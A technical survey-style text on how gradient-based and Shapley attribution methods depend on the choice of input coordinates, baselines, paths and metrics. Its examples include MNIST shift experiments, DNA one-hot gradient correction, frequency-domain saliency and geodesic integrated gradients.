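Gradient times input splits the pairing of the gradient with the input into one term per coordinate. Multiplying coordinate i by dᵢ leaves its term unchanged because the gradient component is divided by dᵢ, but translation changes the terms because it moves the zero point. Invertible linear mixing of the coordinates preserves the sum of the terms. This justifies the common practice in text models of adding the products over a word's whole embedding, since the total is the same in any linear coordinates for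 the embedding space. Adding a constant to all embeddings does change the total, even if the next layer compensates for the shift.

Research on the insides of language models often uses a close relative. In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, A and B, replaces the activation of one component in run A with its activation from run B, and measures the change in output. A component might be a single unit, a layer or an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Testing every component this way takes one run per component. **Attribution patching** estimates all of the changes at once by multiplying the gradient by the activation difference:

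estimated change = g·(a_B − a_A),

where a_A and a_B are the component's activations and g is the gradient of the output with respect to that activation in run A. One backward pass gives g for every component.

The estimate is a pairing, so the hidden unit from the earlier example keeps its score when a developer multiplies its activation by 10. For a component with many units, mixing the units changes their individual scores but not the summed estimate.

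A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter the attribution patching estimate, because the formula uses a straight-line approximation over a finite distance. Suppose the output is the product a₁a₂ of two hidden units, both at 1 in run A and at 0 in run B. The gradient in run A is (1, 1), so attribution patching estimates a change of −1 for each unit, which matches the effect of patching that unit alone. If the model stores u₁ = a₁² instead of a₁, the output is √u₁ · a₂ and the gradient at (1, 1) is (1/2, 1). The estimate for the first unit becomes −1/2, but patching it still changes the output by −1. Activation patching uses only the network's outputs, so a nonlinear change of one unit's scale cannot affect it.

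### Dividing a product between two features

Integrated gradients replace the straight-line approximation by an integral, and their sum is always F(x) − F(b). The division between features still depends on the path, as a short example makes clear. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂,

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path x₁ = x₂ = α, both partial derivatives equal α, and each feature receives ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2.

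Now record the first feature as its square, u₁ = x₁². The baseline and input are still (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the model becomes √u₁ · x₂. On the straight path u₁ = x₂ = α in the new coordinates,

∂f/∂u₁ = x₂/(2√u₁) = √α/2, which integrates to 1/3,

∂f/∂x₂ = √u₁ = √α, which integrates to 2/3.

The predictions, baseline and input are the same as before, but the shares are now 1/3 and 2/3. The straight path in the new coordinates is the curve x₂ = x₁² in the old ones. On a graph with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area to its left. The two regions together fill the unit square. Recording x₁ᵏ instead of x₁² gives shares of 1/(k + 1) and k/(k + 1), so a suitable k > 0 can produce any split with two positive shares.

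These changes occur in practice. Engineers record the strength of a sound as amplitude or as power, which is proportional to amplitude squared, and ordinary image files store a nonlinear function of light intensity.

Path-based attributions survive a separate change of coordinate for each feature, yᵢ = φᵢ(xᵢ), if the user also maps the path into the new coordinates. For a path γ, feature i receives the integral of (∂f/∂xᵢ) dγᵢ. The change divides the derivative by φᵢ'(γᵢ) and multiplies dγᵢ by the same number, so the integral stays the same. Affine changes, which combine a linear map with a translation, keep straight lines straight, so integrated gradients can use a straight path in both coordinate systems. Methods that integrate along curved paths have to justify the curve in some other way.

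The uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients does not determine which coordinates to use. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that two features receive equal scores if swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline. The theorem holds in every coordinate system, but the path it picks out is the straight line in that system. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves x₁x₂ unchanged, but if a nonnegative x₁ is re-encoded as u₁ = x₁², the function becomes √u₁ · x₂, which changes when u₁ and x₂ are swapped. The symmetry axiom then no longer requires equal scores for this function.

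Baseline Shapley values avoid the path. They come from a rule for dividing a total among players in a cooperative game. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their input values one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it switches. The score is the average over all possible orders. With two features,

score of x₁ = ½[f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂)] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂)].

For the product, switching either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, and switching the other as well raises it by 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each receives 1/2. Squaring x₁ doesn't change these scores, because the method evaluates the model only at points where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value, and these points are the same in both encodings.

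Mixing coordinates does change the hybrid inputs, because switching height holds weight fixed in one encoding and excess weight fixed in the other. For the clinic's linear model, baseline Shapley values equal the gradient products, so the score for height again rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

The method has practical drawbacks. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, that even one order takes 10,000 calls to the network, and that some hybrids may not resemble anything in the training data.

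### Scale invariance and ordinality in cost sharing

Economists faced the same problem in deciding how to divide the cost of a shared facility among its users. Each user i demands a quantity qᵢ of some good, and the total cost is C(q). The cost function corresponds to the model, the demands to the input, and zero demand to the baseline. Integrated gradients then correspond to the Aumann–Shapley rule, and baseline Shapley values to the Shapley–Shubik rule.

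Two axioms from this literature correspond to two of the re-encodings. Scale invariance requires that the shares don't depend on units. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) gives the example of kilos and tons. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) proposed ordinality, which requires shares to stay the same under essentially all increasing changes of the measuring scales. The Aumann–Shapley rule satisfies scale invariance but not ordinality, while the Shapley–Shubik rule satisfies both.

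Wang and Zhu (2002), in *Ordinal proportional cost sharing*, reproduce Sprumont's example, in which travelling to a destination from two places at distances t₁ and t₂ costs t₁ + √t₂ + t₁√t₂. Both distances are 1, and the Aumann–Shapley shares are 5/3 and 4/3. Measuring travel time instead of distance turns the same cost into t₁ + t₂ + t₁t₂, and both shares become 3/2. Another rule, a normalised form of gradient times input, multiplies each marginal cost by the quantity and rescales the products to add up to the total cost. Its shares change from 2 and 1 to 3/2 each. The Shapley–Shubik shares are 3/2 each in both versions, because either trip alone costs 1 and the two together cost 3.

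Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, work out what scale invariance leaves open. They consider only rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing for a good that never affects the cost. Within this class, they combine scale invariance with one further axiom at a time:

- Demand monotonicity means that nobody pays less after demanding more. With scale invariance, it leaves the rules that average over orders of joining, such as Shapley–Shubik.
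- Average cost pricing applies when the cost depends only on the total quantity, and makes each user pay in proportion to the quantity demanded. With scale invariance, it leaves only the Aumann–Shapley rule.

Sundararajan and Najmi extend these results to machine learning. Their version of scale invariance also covers shifts of the zero point, so a temperature should receive the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values satisfy it, along with linearity, symmetry and a zero score for unused features. Adding demand monotonicity to these requirements leaves only baseline Shapley values. Adding proportionality instead, which is Sundararajan and Najmi's counterpart of average cost pricing, leaves only integrated gradients.

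For f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), integrated gradients assign 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, whereas baseline Shapley values assign 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients a little more principled here. But the proportionality axiom applies only when the model adds the raw features together, which assumes they share a unit and are measured on additive scales. Anyone who finds the axiom compelling has already accepted those scales, so the uniqueness result cannot help choose them.

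The conflict is general. No additive rule that charges nothing for irrelevant goods satisfies both ordinality and average cost pricing, as Wang and Zhu recall from earlier work. Sprumont's way out, which they extend from two goods to any number, gives up additivity. It looks for new scales in which every marginal cost equals 1 along the line from zero to the demand, and then charges in proportion to the quantities on those scales. In the original coordinates this amounts to following the path

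dxᵢ/ds = q*ᵢ / ∂ᵢC(x(s)),

where q*ᵢ is the demand on the new scale. Each component of the derivative appears as a reciprocal. Yao and colleagues' rule r/q, the exception to their theorem in one dimension, has the same form. Once the axes are fixed, every feature is a one-dimensional space of its own, and the exception applies to each separately.

Neural networks rarely meet the conditions for this construction, because their derivatives are often zero or negative. Wang and Zhu's theorem assumes that marginal costs stay above some positive minimum, and they give an example in which a good has no effect on the cost and no suitable scale exists.

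Shapley values can also use data in place of a baseline. One version sets the value of a group of features to the model's average output over the training examples that agree with the input on those features. A one-to-one change of a feature's scale doesn't affect which examples agree exactly, but exact agreement is rare with continuous data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of an input's values are unique in the data, every feature receives the same score, even features that the model ignores. Their linear model, fitted to data on 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, yet adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. To fix this, they counted examples as matching if each feature was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the scores then depended on the width. Nonlinear changes of scale can again alter the scores, because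 they can change which examples fall within that width.

### The MNIST experiments

The best-known test of attribution under re-encoding uses only translations of the input. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose an axiom called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to respond to a transformation of the input in the same way as the model does. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and it reached 98.3% accuracy after ten passes through the data.

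They then built a second network for images shifted by a constant array m, so that x' = x + m. A unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b before its nonlinearity. Replacing b by b − wᵀm cancels the shift, and all other parameters stay the same. The two networks make the same prediction for each digit, so any difference between their heatmaps comes from the attribution method.

In the first experiment m was −1 at every pixel, which moved the values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Raw gradients gave identical maps for the two networks. So did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, two methods that try to isolate the input pattern that activates a network's higher layers. The methods that divide the output among the pixels had mixed results, in this experiment and in two more with other shifts:

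| Method | −1 at every pixel | Checkered box | Drawing of a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same | Same |

The black baseline is an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. When all pixels shift by −1, that value shifts too, so the difference between input and baseline is unchanged. The checkered box shifts some pixels more than others, which a baseline with the same value at every pixel cannot match, so the box appears in the heatmap. PatternAttribution passed because it takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not affect. SmoothGrad had the same result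 as the method it averaged.

Kindermans and colleagues chose a heatmap of a cat, then calculated the input shift needed to produce it. Gradient times input on the shifted image is g multiplied by x + m, pixel by pixel, where g is the gradient, x is the original image and m is the shift. Setting this equal to the desired map s for one particular image gives mᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. A cat appeared in the explanation of a digit for every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

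Raw gradients passed the shift tests because a constant shift is the only one of the four re-encodings that always leaves the gradient array unchanged. A test using per-feature scaling would have given the opposite result. If an image's gradient g has no zero entries, we can rescale the inputs to make its saliency map match any picture with brightness cᵢ > 0 at each pixel i. We set sᵢ = cᵢ/|gᵢ|, store each pixel as xᵢ/sᵢ, and multiply its outgoing weights by sᵢ. The predictions stay the same, but the new gradient has absolute value cᵢ at pixel i. Gradient times input, which failed all of the shift tests, doesn't change under this scaling.

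Data preparation provides less contrived cases. Switching from a 0–1 scale to 0–255 divides every gradient entry by 255, which leaves the pattern in a saliency map unchanged. Dividing each pixel by its own standard deviation multiplies its gradient entry by that standard deviation. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, so their standard deviations are tiny and the map fades towards the edges.

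Kindermans and colleagues claim to show that at least one harmless transformation misleads many methods, but they don't claim that gradients are safe in general. They suggest normalising the data to counter the shift. Subtracting each pixel's mean would undo any constant shift, and dividing by the standard deviation would also undo scaling, but the normalisation then determines the units in which a saliency map compares pixels.

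### Should the baseline move with the data?

One objection is that the experiments changed the baseline along with the coordinates. MNIST digits are white on black. An array of zeros is a black image in the first encoding but a white one in the [−1, 0] encoding. The two heatmaps are therefore based on comparisons with different reference images, so they should differ. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that it is unfair to shift the black baseline with the data while keeping the zero baseline fixed. When Tan reran the test and shifted the zero baseline by the same amount as the images, the result was the original heatmap.

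Tan also reports that this failed for a cross-shaped shift, and concludes that non-uniform shifts produce an entirely new model. The algebra contradicts both the reported failure and Tan's conclusion if the baseline receives the same shift as the image at each pixel. With x' = x + m and b' = b + m, the difference x' − b' equals x − b, and the second network has the same gradient at b' + α(x' − b') as the first has at b + α(x − b). The integrated gradients are therefore identical for any m, whether it is a cross, a checkered box or a cat. Tan's explanation relies on curves of the model's uncertainty for images whose pixels all have the same value, but the pixels of a baseline with a cross added to it have different values.

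For translations, then, the reply fully answers the criticism of integrated gradients. The definition of scale invariance that Sundararajan and Najmi use already converts the baseline together with the input. It answers less of the criticism in other respects:

- Gradient times input has no explicit baseline to convert. The user has to replace it with gradient times (input − baseline), which is a different score.
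- The reply assumes that the baseline is a particular input, such as a black image, which the user can follow from one encoding to another. An all-zero embedding in a text model usually corresponds to no word. Two developers who each choose zero in their own coordinates may be using different points without knowing it.
- Under a nonlinear change, the user has to convert the path as well as the baseline, as in the x₁x₂ example.

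Moving the baseline correctly also doesn't help with choosing it. Tan proposes the input at which the model's class probabilities are most even. This definition uses only the model's outputs, so an input that maximizes evenness still does so after any re-encoding. But Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, using the raw gradient as the direction of each step. If there are several maxima, the one the search reaches can therefore depend on the coordinates.

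In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to report five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Researchers should also report the input coordinates, because whether a path is straight or noise is isotropic depends on them.

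### Frequency, wavelet and colour coordinates

Researchers working on sound and other time series now change coordinates on purpose. A Fourier transform, for example, turns a recording from a list of values over time into a sum of waves, which is an invertible mixing of the features. To compute attributions in the new coordinates without retraining, they place the inverse transform in front of the trained network and differentiate with respect to the transformed input. *CENDRe* (2026) does this by inserting a transform and its inverse for attribution only, so the network's predictions do not change.

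Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend integrated gradients to such coordinates. They built a small network by hand, with a low-pass and a high-pass filter, to separate waves around 1 Hz from waves around 4 Hz, so they knew how it worked. In time coordinates, integrated gradients highlighted moments at regular intervals, which gave little idea of the mechanism. In frequency coordinates, they highlighted a single component, at 1 Hz or 4 Hz. Because the Fourier transform is linear, both maps use the same straight path and their scores have the same sum. They differ only in the axes along which they divide that sum. Kechris and colleagues therefore treat choosing the axes as part of explaining the network. The known filters give a reason to prefer frequencies in this example, but with most trained networks the researcher is still trying to discover the mechanism.

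Their method adds the contributions of the real and imaginary parts of each Fourier coefficient. Shifting the recording in time mixes the two parts, which would change their separate scores but leaves the sum unchanged, just as mixing the coordinates within a word's embedding leaves the word's total unchanged. They also use the complex cepstrum, which involves the logarithm of a Fourier transform. A straight path in cepstral coordinates is generally curved in time coordinates, so switching to the cepstrum changes the path as well as the axes.

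Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, measure how far time and frequency attributions diverge. They use a form of the uncertainty principle. If a signal of length N has N_t nonzero values, and its Fourier transform has N_f, then

N_t · N_f ≥ N,

so the two cannot both be concentrated in a few places. Attributions are seldom exactly zero, so in practice they use a version that ignores small values. If a time map and a frequency map together violate the bound, they cannot be Fourier transforms of each other, and Rezaei and colleagues conclude that they highlight different features.

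On one class of synthetic signals with both a short distinctive shape and a dominant frequency, explanations of a ResNet violated the bound in 76% of cases for DeepLIFT, 40% for integrated gradients and 8% for gradient times input. The rate for plain saliency was 0% in this test and in every other test on the ResNet and on a fully connected network. The transformation law for covectors explains the saliency result. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the gradient in frequency coordinates is the Fourier transform of the gradient in time coordinates, up to a constant and a sign convention, and the pair must obey the bound. Multiplying the gradient by the input, entry by entry, breaks this relation because the product depends on the axes.

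The violation rates are harder to interpret as a count of signals with two features. On the other class of signals with both features, DeepLIFT violated the bound in 0% of cases and integrated gradients in 4%. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to perturbed inputs, violated it in 94% and 100% of cases on the two classes that contained only the short shape.

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) describes the Wavelet Attribution Method of Kasmi and colleagues, which applies ordinary gradient-based scores to the coefficients of wavelets (short waves localised in time or space). It criticises this and similar methods for tying their components to fixed mathematical transforms. In this report's terms, the coordinate axes come from a signal-processing convention.

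Adding colour to an input can be a misleading test of re-encoding. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares attributions for heart recordings drawn as a black trace and in colour. The colours add no information, because the signal determines them, but the classifier starts from weights learned on natural photographs and responds differently to coloured images. The attributions therefore belong to a different function, as the paper points out. A colour map also turns one number into three, so the signal can reach only a curve in the space of colours. The gradient also includes sensitivity to changes that lead off this curve, to colours that no recording would produce.

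## Does keeping to realistic inputs remove the need to choose a metric?

Keeping to inputs that can occur, and so excluding colours that never appear in the heart images, does not remove the need to choose a metric. The rate of change along a realistic displacement needs no metric, because it is a pairing of the gradient with that displacement. But a separate score for each feature still depends on a metric, and so does the choice of a path between two realistic inputs. Most published methods take that metric from the pixel values or letter codes in which the data happen to be stored.

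### Restricting a gradient to a surface

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that realistic inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. At each point, the displacements that stay on the surface to first order form its tangent space. If the surface has k dimensions and the columns of an n × k matrix B span the tangent space, each displacement in it has the form Bu for some list u of k numbers. The output then changes at the rate

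g·(Bu) = (Bᵀg)·u,

so Bᵀg contains everything the gradient implies about movement on the surface. No metric enters the calculation. But Bᵀg has only k entries, and many gradient arrays lead to the same one. Adding any array c with Bᵀc = 0 to g changes nothing on the surface.

To score the n original features, we have to pick one array from this family. The usual way is orthogonal projection. It converts the gradient to a displacement, removes the part at right angles to the tangent space, and converts the rest back to a gradient array. Under a metric G, the result is

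GB(BᵀGB)^(-1)Bᵀg.

This is the shortest array in the family when the length of a gradient g is √(gᵀG^(-1)g), and changing G generally changes which array is shortest.

Suppose the clinic's patients all lie on a line along which weight rises by one kilogram for each extra centimetre of height. The reference person of 1.70 m and 70 kg and the person of 1.80 m and 80 kg are then both on this line, and the output still rises by 0.7 between them.

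| Gradient array | Entries per metre and per kilogram | Height's score | Weight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0.05) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Projected with G = I in metres and kilograms | (0.0007, 0.07) | 0.0001 | 0.6999 |
| Projected with G = I in centimetres and kilograms | (3.5, 0.035) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The data provide no basis for choosing between these rows, because height and weight never vary separately among these patients. Reporting Bᵀg itself would avoid the projection, but its entries are derivatives with respect to coordinates on the surface, so their ranking by size depends on the units of those coordinates.

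### DNA sequences on a simplex

In genomics the surface is known exactly. A one-hot encoding represents each position in a DNA sequence by four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always add up to 1. The points with non-negative entries that add up to 1 form a simplex, here a three-dimensional tetrahedron in four-dimensional space.

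The entries of any displacement v within the simplex add up to zero. Changing A to G, for example, is the displacement (−1, 0, 1, 0). Adding a constant c to all four gradient entries at a position therefore changes the gradient's pairing with v by c(v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) = 0. A network's gradient can include such a constant without any change in its predictions, because adding c(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the network's function adds c to each gradient entry, and this term is zero for every sequence.

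*Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives an example of the same ambiguity in a model's parameters. Each sequence is a single letter, A or B, and the model predicts a constant plus that letter's contribution. With the parameters listed as (constant, A, B), (0, 0, 2) predicts 0 for A and 2 for B, and so does (z, −z, 2 − z) for every number z. Requiring the two contributions to sum to zero selects (1, −1, 1). All three parameters vary with z, but the contribution of B minus that of A is always 2.

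Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, argue that this freedom adds noise to attribution maps. Training data constrain the network only on the simplex, so its behaviour elsewhere depends partly on its random initial weights. Good test accuracy doesn't help, because test sequences lie on the simplex too. Their correction subtracts the mean of the four gradient entries at each position:

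corrected g_a = g_a − (g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T)/4.

They derive it by removing the component of the gradient along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the unit vector at right angles to the simplex.

To test the correction, they generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and planted known motifs, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to. They trained four convolutional networks 50 times each and compared saliency maps, integrated gradients and two other kinds of map with the planted motifs. The corrected maps consistently matched the motifs better. An earlier workshop paper, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), called the improvement "small, but significant". Most gradients were already close to the simplex, and their angles to it had a standard deviation of about 25 degrees. The later paper found angles above 60 degrees at about 5–15% of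 positions and above 30 degrees at about 20–40%.

Subtracting the mean from the gradient was almost certain to improve one of the three similarity measures. Majdandzic and colleagues computed the cosine between each map and the true motif probabilities after subtracting 0.25 from every probability, so the four true values at each position add up to zero. Subtracting the mean from a gradient doesn't change its dot product with such an array and cannot make the gradient longer, so any positive cosine must rise or stay the same. This also explains the upper limit that Majdandzic and Koo plotted for the improvement in cosine at a position, 1 − cos(angle), which is 0.09 at 25 degrees. The other two measures are better evidence because they are based on whether gradient times input separates motif positions from background positions, and the algebra doesn't guarantee an improvement there.

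The true map is unknown for real protein-binding data, so the researchers compared individual saliency maps with the average map of 50 networks. Positions with large angles again improved most. Averaging cancels random variation between networks, so this comparison supports the claim that the off-simplex part is mostly random, but it can't show that the average map is right.

The correction assumes the Euclidean metric on the four one-hot coordinates. Symmetry between the letters is a good argument for mean subtraction, since any metric that treats the four letters alike gives the same answer. But we don't have to treat them alike. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, study models that are linear in their parameters. They show that each positive definite matrix Λ selects, from the parameter arrays θ that give the same predictions, the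 one with the smallest θᵀΛθ. One useful family of choices assigns each letter a frequency p and makes the p-weighted mean of the parameters zero. Applied to a gradient, this is orthogonal projection under a diagonal metric with entries 1/p.

Consider a position where the letter is A and the gradient entries for A, C, G and T are (6, 2, 2, 2):

| Quantity subtracted | Corrected entries | Score for the letter present |
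|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6, 2, 2, 2) | 6 |
| Plain mean | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 3 |
| Mean weighted 30% for A and T, 20% for C and G | (2.8, −1.2, −1.2, −1.2) | 2.8 |
| Entry for A | (0, −4, −4, −4) | 0 |

At another position, where the letter is C and the entries are (2, 6, 2, 2), the plain mean also gives 3, but the weighted mean gives 3.2. The two positions therefore tie under only one of the metrics. In every row of the table, changing A to another letter lowers the output by 4, to first order. *In silico* mutagenesis, which changes a letter and runs the network again, needs no correction, as Majdandzic and colleagues point out.

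Dropping the fourth number doesn't avoid the choice either, because the encoding then determines the reference letter. If (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) stand for A, C and G, and (0, 0, 0) stands for T, then T is the reference letter and the gradient at the first position is (4, 0, 0).

Posfai and colleagues use this freedom to answer different questions with one model. They fitted it to measurements of how strongly almost all 160,000 variants at four positions of the protein GB1 bind to an antibody. When the frequencies are equal, the parameters describe differences from an average variant, which scores about 20 times lower than the natural protein. When the frequencies are concentrated on variants with glycine at position 41, many of which bind well, the parameters describe mutations within that group. The model makes the same predictions in both cases.

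### Do gradients lie along the data?

Photographs have no equation like x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T = 1, so researchers have to estimate the surface. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, do this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Their hypothesis is that an attribution explains more the closer it lies to the tangent space of the data. They measure closeness by

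‖projection of the attribution onto the tangent space‖ / ‖attribution‖,

which runs from 0 to 1.

One of the six datasets, MNIST32, consists of 32 by 32 pixel digits that a decoder generated from 10 latent numbers. The decoder's Jacobian gives the exact tangent space at each image. A random array would have a fraction of about √(10/1,024), or 0.1, of its length in that space. For a classifier trained on these digits, the fraction averaged 0.31 for the raw gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the gradient's fraction to 0.68. On all six datasets, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had larger fractions than the raw gradient.

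In 600 comparisons of tangent and orthogonal parts, participants judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and the orthogonal part never. When they compared two attributions for the same digit, with average tangent fractions of 0.38 and 0.32, they preferred the one with the larger fraction 315 times and the other 143 times. Bordt and colleagues treat alignment as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, because a random array from the tangent space also looks structured but is unrelated to the model.

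The fraction of the gradient that lies in the tangent space depends on the Euclidean metric. For the clinic's patients on their line, this fraction is 0.03 with height in metres and 0.92 with height in centimetres. A random array has a fraction of roughly 0.7, so the same model is much worse than random in metres and better in centimetres. The problem is milder for pixels because they share a brightness scale, and participants judge a picture in pixel coordinates anyway. Even so, the attributions that multiply by the input are lists of terms in a sum, and their angle with the tangent space has no meaning apart from pixel coordinates. Multiplying by the input also sets the score of every black pixel to zero. Digits hardly vary near the edges of the image, so this alone may bring gradient times input closer to the tangent space, whatever the classifier has learned.

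Part of one of their theoretical results does not depend on the metric. They construct data on a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half of its length and at right angles to it for the rest. A classifier that predicts the sign of the first coordinate makes no errors, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere. The gradient lies in the tangent space for just under half of the inputs and is orthogonal to it for just under half. The first of these properties depends on the metric, but "orthogonal" here means that g·v = 0 for every realistic displacement v, which is a statement about pairings and holds in all coordinates. For the inputs with orthogonal gradients, no small realistic change affects the output, even though the classifier is perfect.

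### Shortest paths through a generative model

Integrated gradients average the derivative along a straight line, and the line from a black image to a photograph passes through dim copies of the photograph that may resemble nothing in the training data. Any other path from the baseline b to the input x would also give scores that add up to F(x) − F(b), and researchers have proposed many replacements for the line. *FRInGe* (2026), which itself builds a path from the Fisher metric, reviews several of them. Guided Integrated Gradients moves first along features with small partial derivatives, so its path can change with the units. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it. Other methods use a geodesic, the shortest path under a metric that can vary from point to point. The length of a path γ is

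L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √(γ'(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ'(t)) dt.

On the clinic's line, only one path joins two patients without doubling back, but on a surface with two or more dimensions there are infinitely many, so keeping to the surface doesn't determine the path. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains a related case, in which the inputs are nodes of a graph. A graph has no straight lines, and several paths can tie for the shortest.

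Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, take the metric from a generative model:

1. They train a variational autoencoder on the images. Its decoder D turns a latent code z into an image D(z).
2. A small latent displacement u changes the image by J_D u, where J_D is the decoder's Jacobian. The squared length of u is the squared Euclidean length of this change, uᵀJ_DᵀJ_D u, so the latent metric is J_DᵀJ_D.
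3. An optimiser finds a path of latent codes that is approximately the shortest between the codes of the baseline and the image.
4. The decoder turns the codes into images, and the method integrates the classifier's gradient along them.

They trained the classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions of photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in an attribution when the input moves by up to a fixed Euclidean distance. Infidelity is the mean squared error when the attribution is used to predict the effect of perturbations.

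| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 6.41 | 0.67 | 12.19 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also altered images so that integrated gradients would produce a misleading map while the prediction stayed the same. Across three kinds of classifier, the similarity between the maps before and after the alteration was 0.35–0.48 for integrated gradients and 0.71–0.91 for the geodesic version. This attack targeted the straight path, and they acknowledge that a new attack could target the geodesic one.

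These differences are large, but they don't isolate the metric's contribution. Enhanced Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line between latent codes, also passes only through images that the decoder can produce. It appears in the visual comparisons but not in the measurements, and for one image its map closely resembled the geodesic one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using the decoder, and any reasonable latent path might provide it. A black baseline image is also not a realistic picture of a pet, so the researchers added black and white images to the autoencoder's training data.

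The generative model supplies the surface, but the metric J_DᵀJ_D measures lengths on it by Euclidean distance between pixel arrays. This metric transforms correctly when someone relabels the latent codes, since the change in the image stays the same. That is an advantage over a straight latent line, which a nonlinear relabelling would bend. The metric doesn't transform correctly when the pixel coordinates change. If x' = Ax, the decoder's Jacobian becomes AJ_D and the same formula gives J_DᵀAᵀAJ_D, which differs from the original metric by more than a constant factor unless AᵀA is a multiple of the identity on the tangent space. Storing each pixel as a brightness and two colour differences could therefore change the shortest path, even though the set of images is the same. To prevent this, the user would have to specify a pixel metric H, use J_DᵀHJ_D, and convert H along with the pixels.

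### Shortest paths from the model's own gradient

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, need no generative model. They take the metric from the Jacobian of the model they want to explain. For a single output with gradient g, it is

G = ggᵀ,

and the length of a displacement v is |g·v|, the size of the change it causes in the output. This metric has no Euclidean part. Under x' = Ax, G becomes A^(-T)ggᵀA^(-1), exactly as the transformation law requires.

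The metric achieves this by being degenerate, in that every displacement along a contour of the output has length zero. The length of a path is therefore the total rise and fall of the output along it. Every path on which the output never reverses has the minimum possible length, |F(x) − F(b)|. The straight line is one of these paths whenever the output only rises or only falls along it, so this metric usually gives no reason to leave the line. Any path has to pass through all the output values between its two ends, and crossing them adds the same length whether the gradient is large or small. Salek and Enguehard's claim that the geodesic avoids regions with large gradients therefore doesn't follow either.

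Their main theorem fails for a similar reason. They propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to |F(x) − F(b)|, and state that a path satisfies it if and only if the path is a geodesic. Take f = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The partial derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path gives the scores 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. The straight line is a geodesic here, and it violates the axiom. The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, but a path that did so here would leave (0, 0) along (1, −1) and never reach (2, 1). The axiom also depends on the axes. If we use x₁ and s = x₁ − x₂ as the inputs instead, the model is f = s, the scores are 0 and 1, and every path satisfies the axiom.

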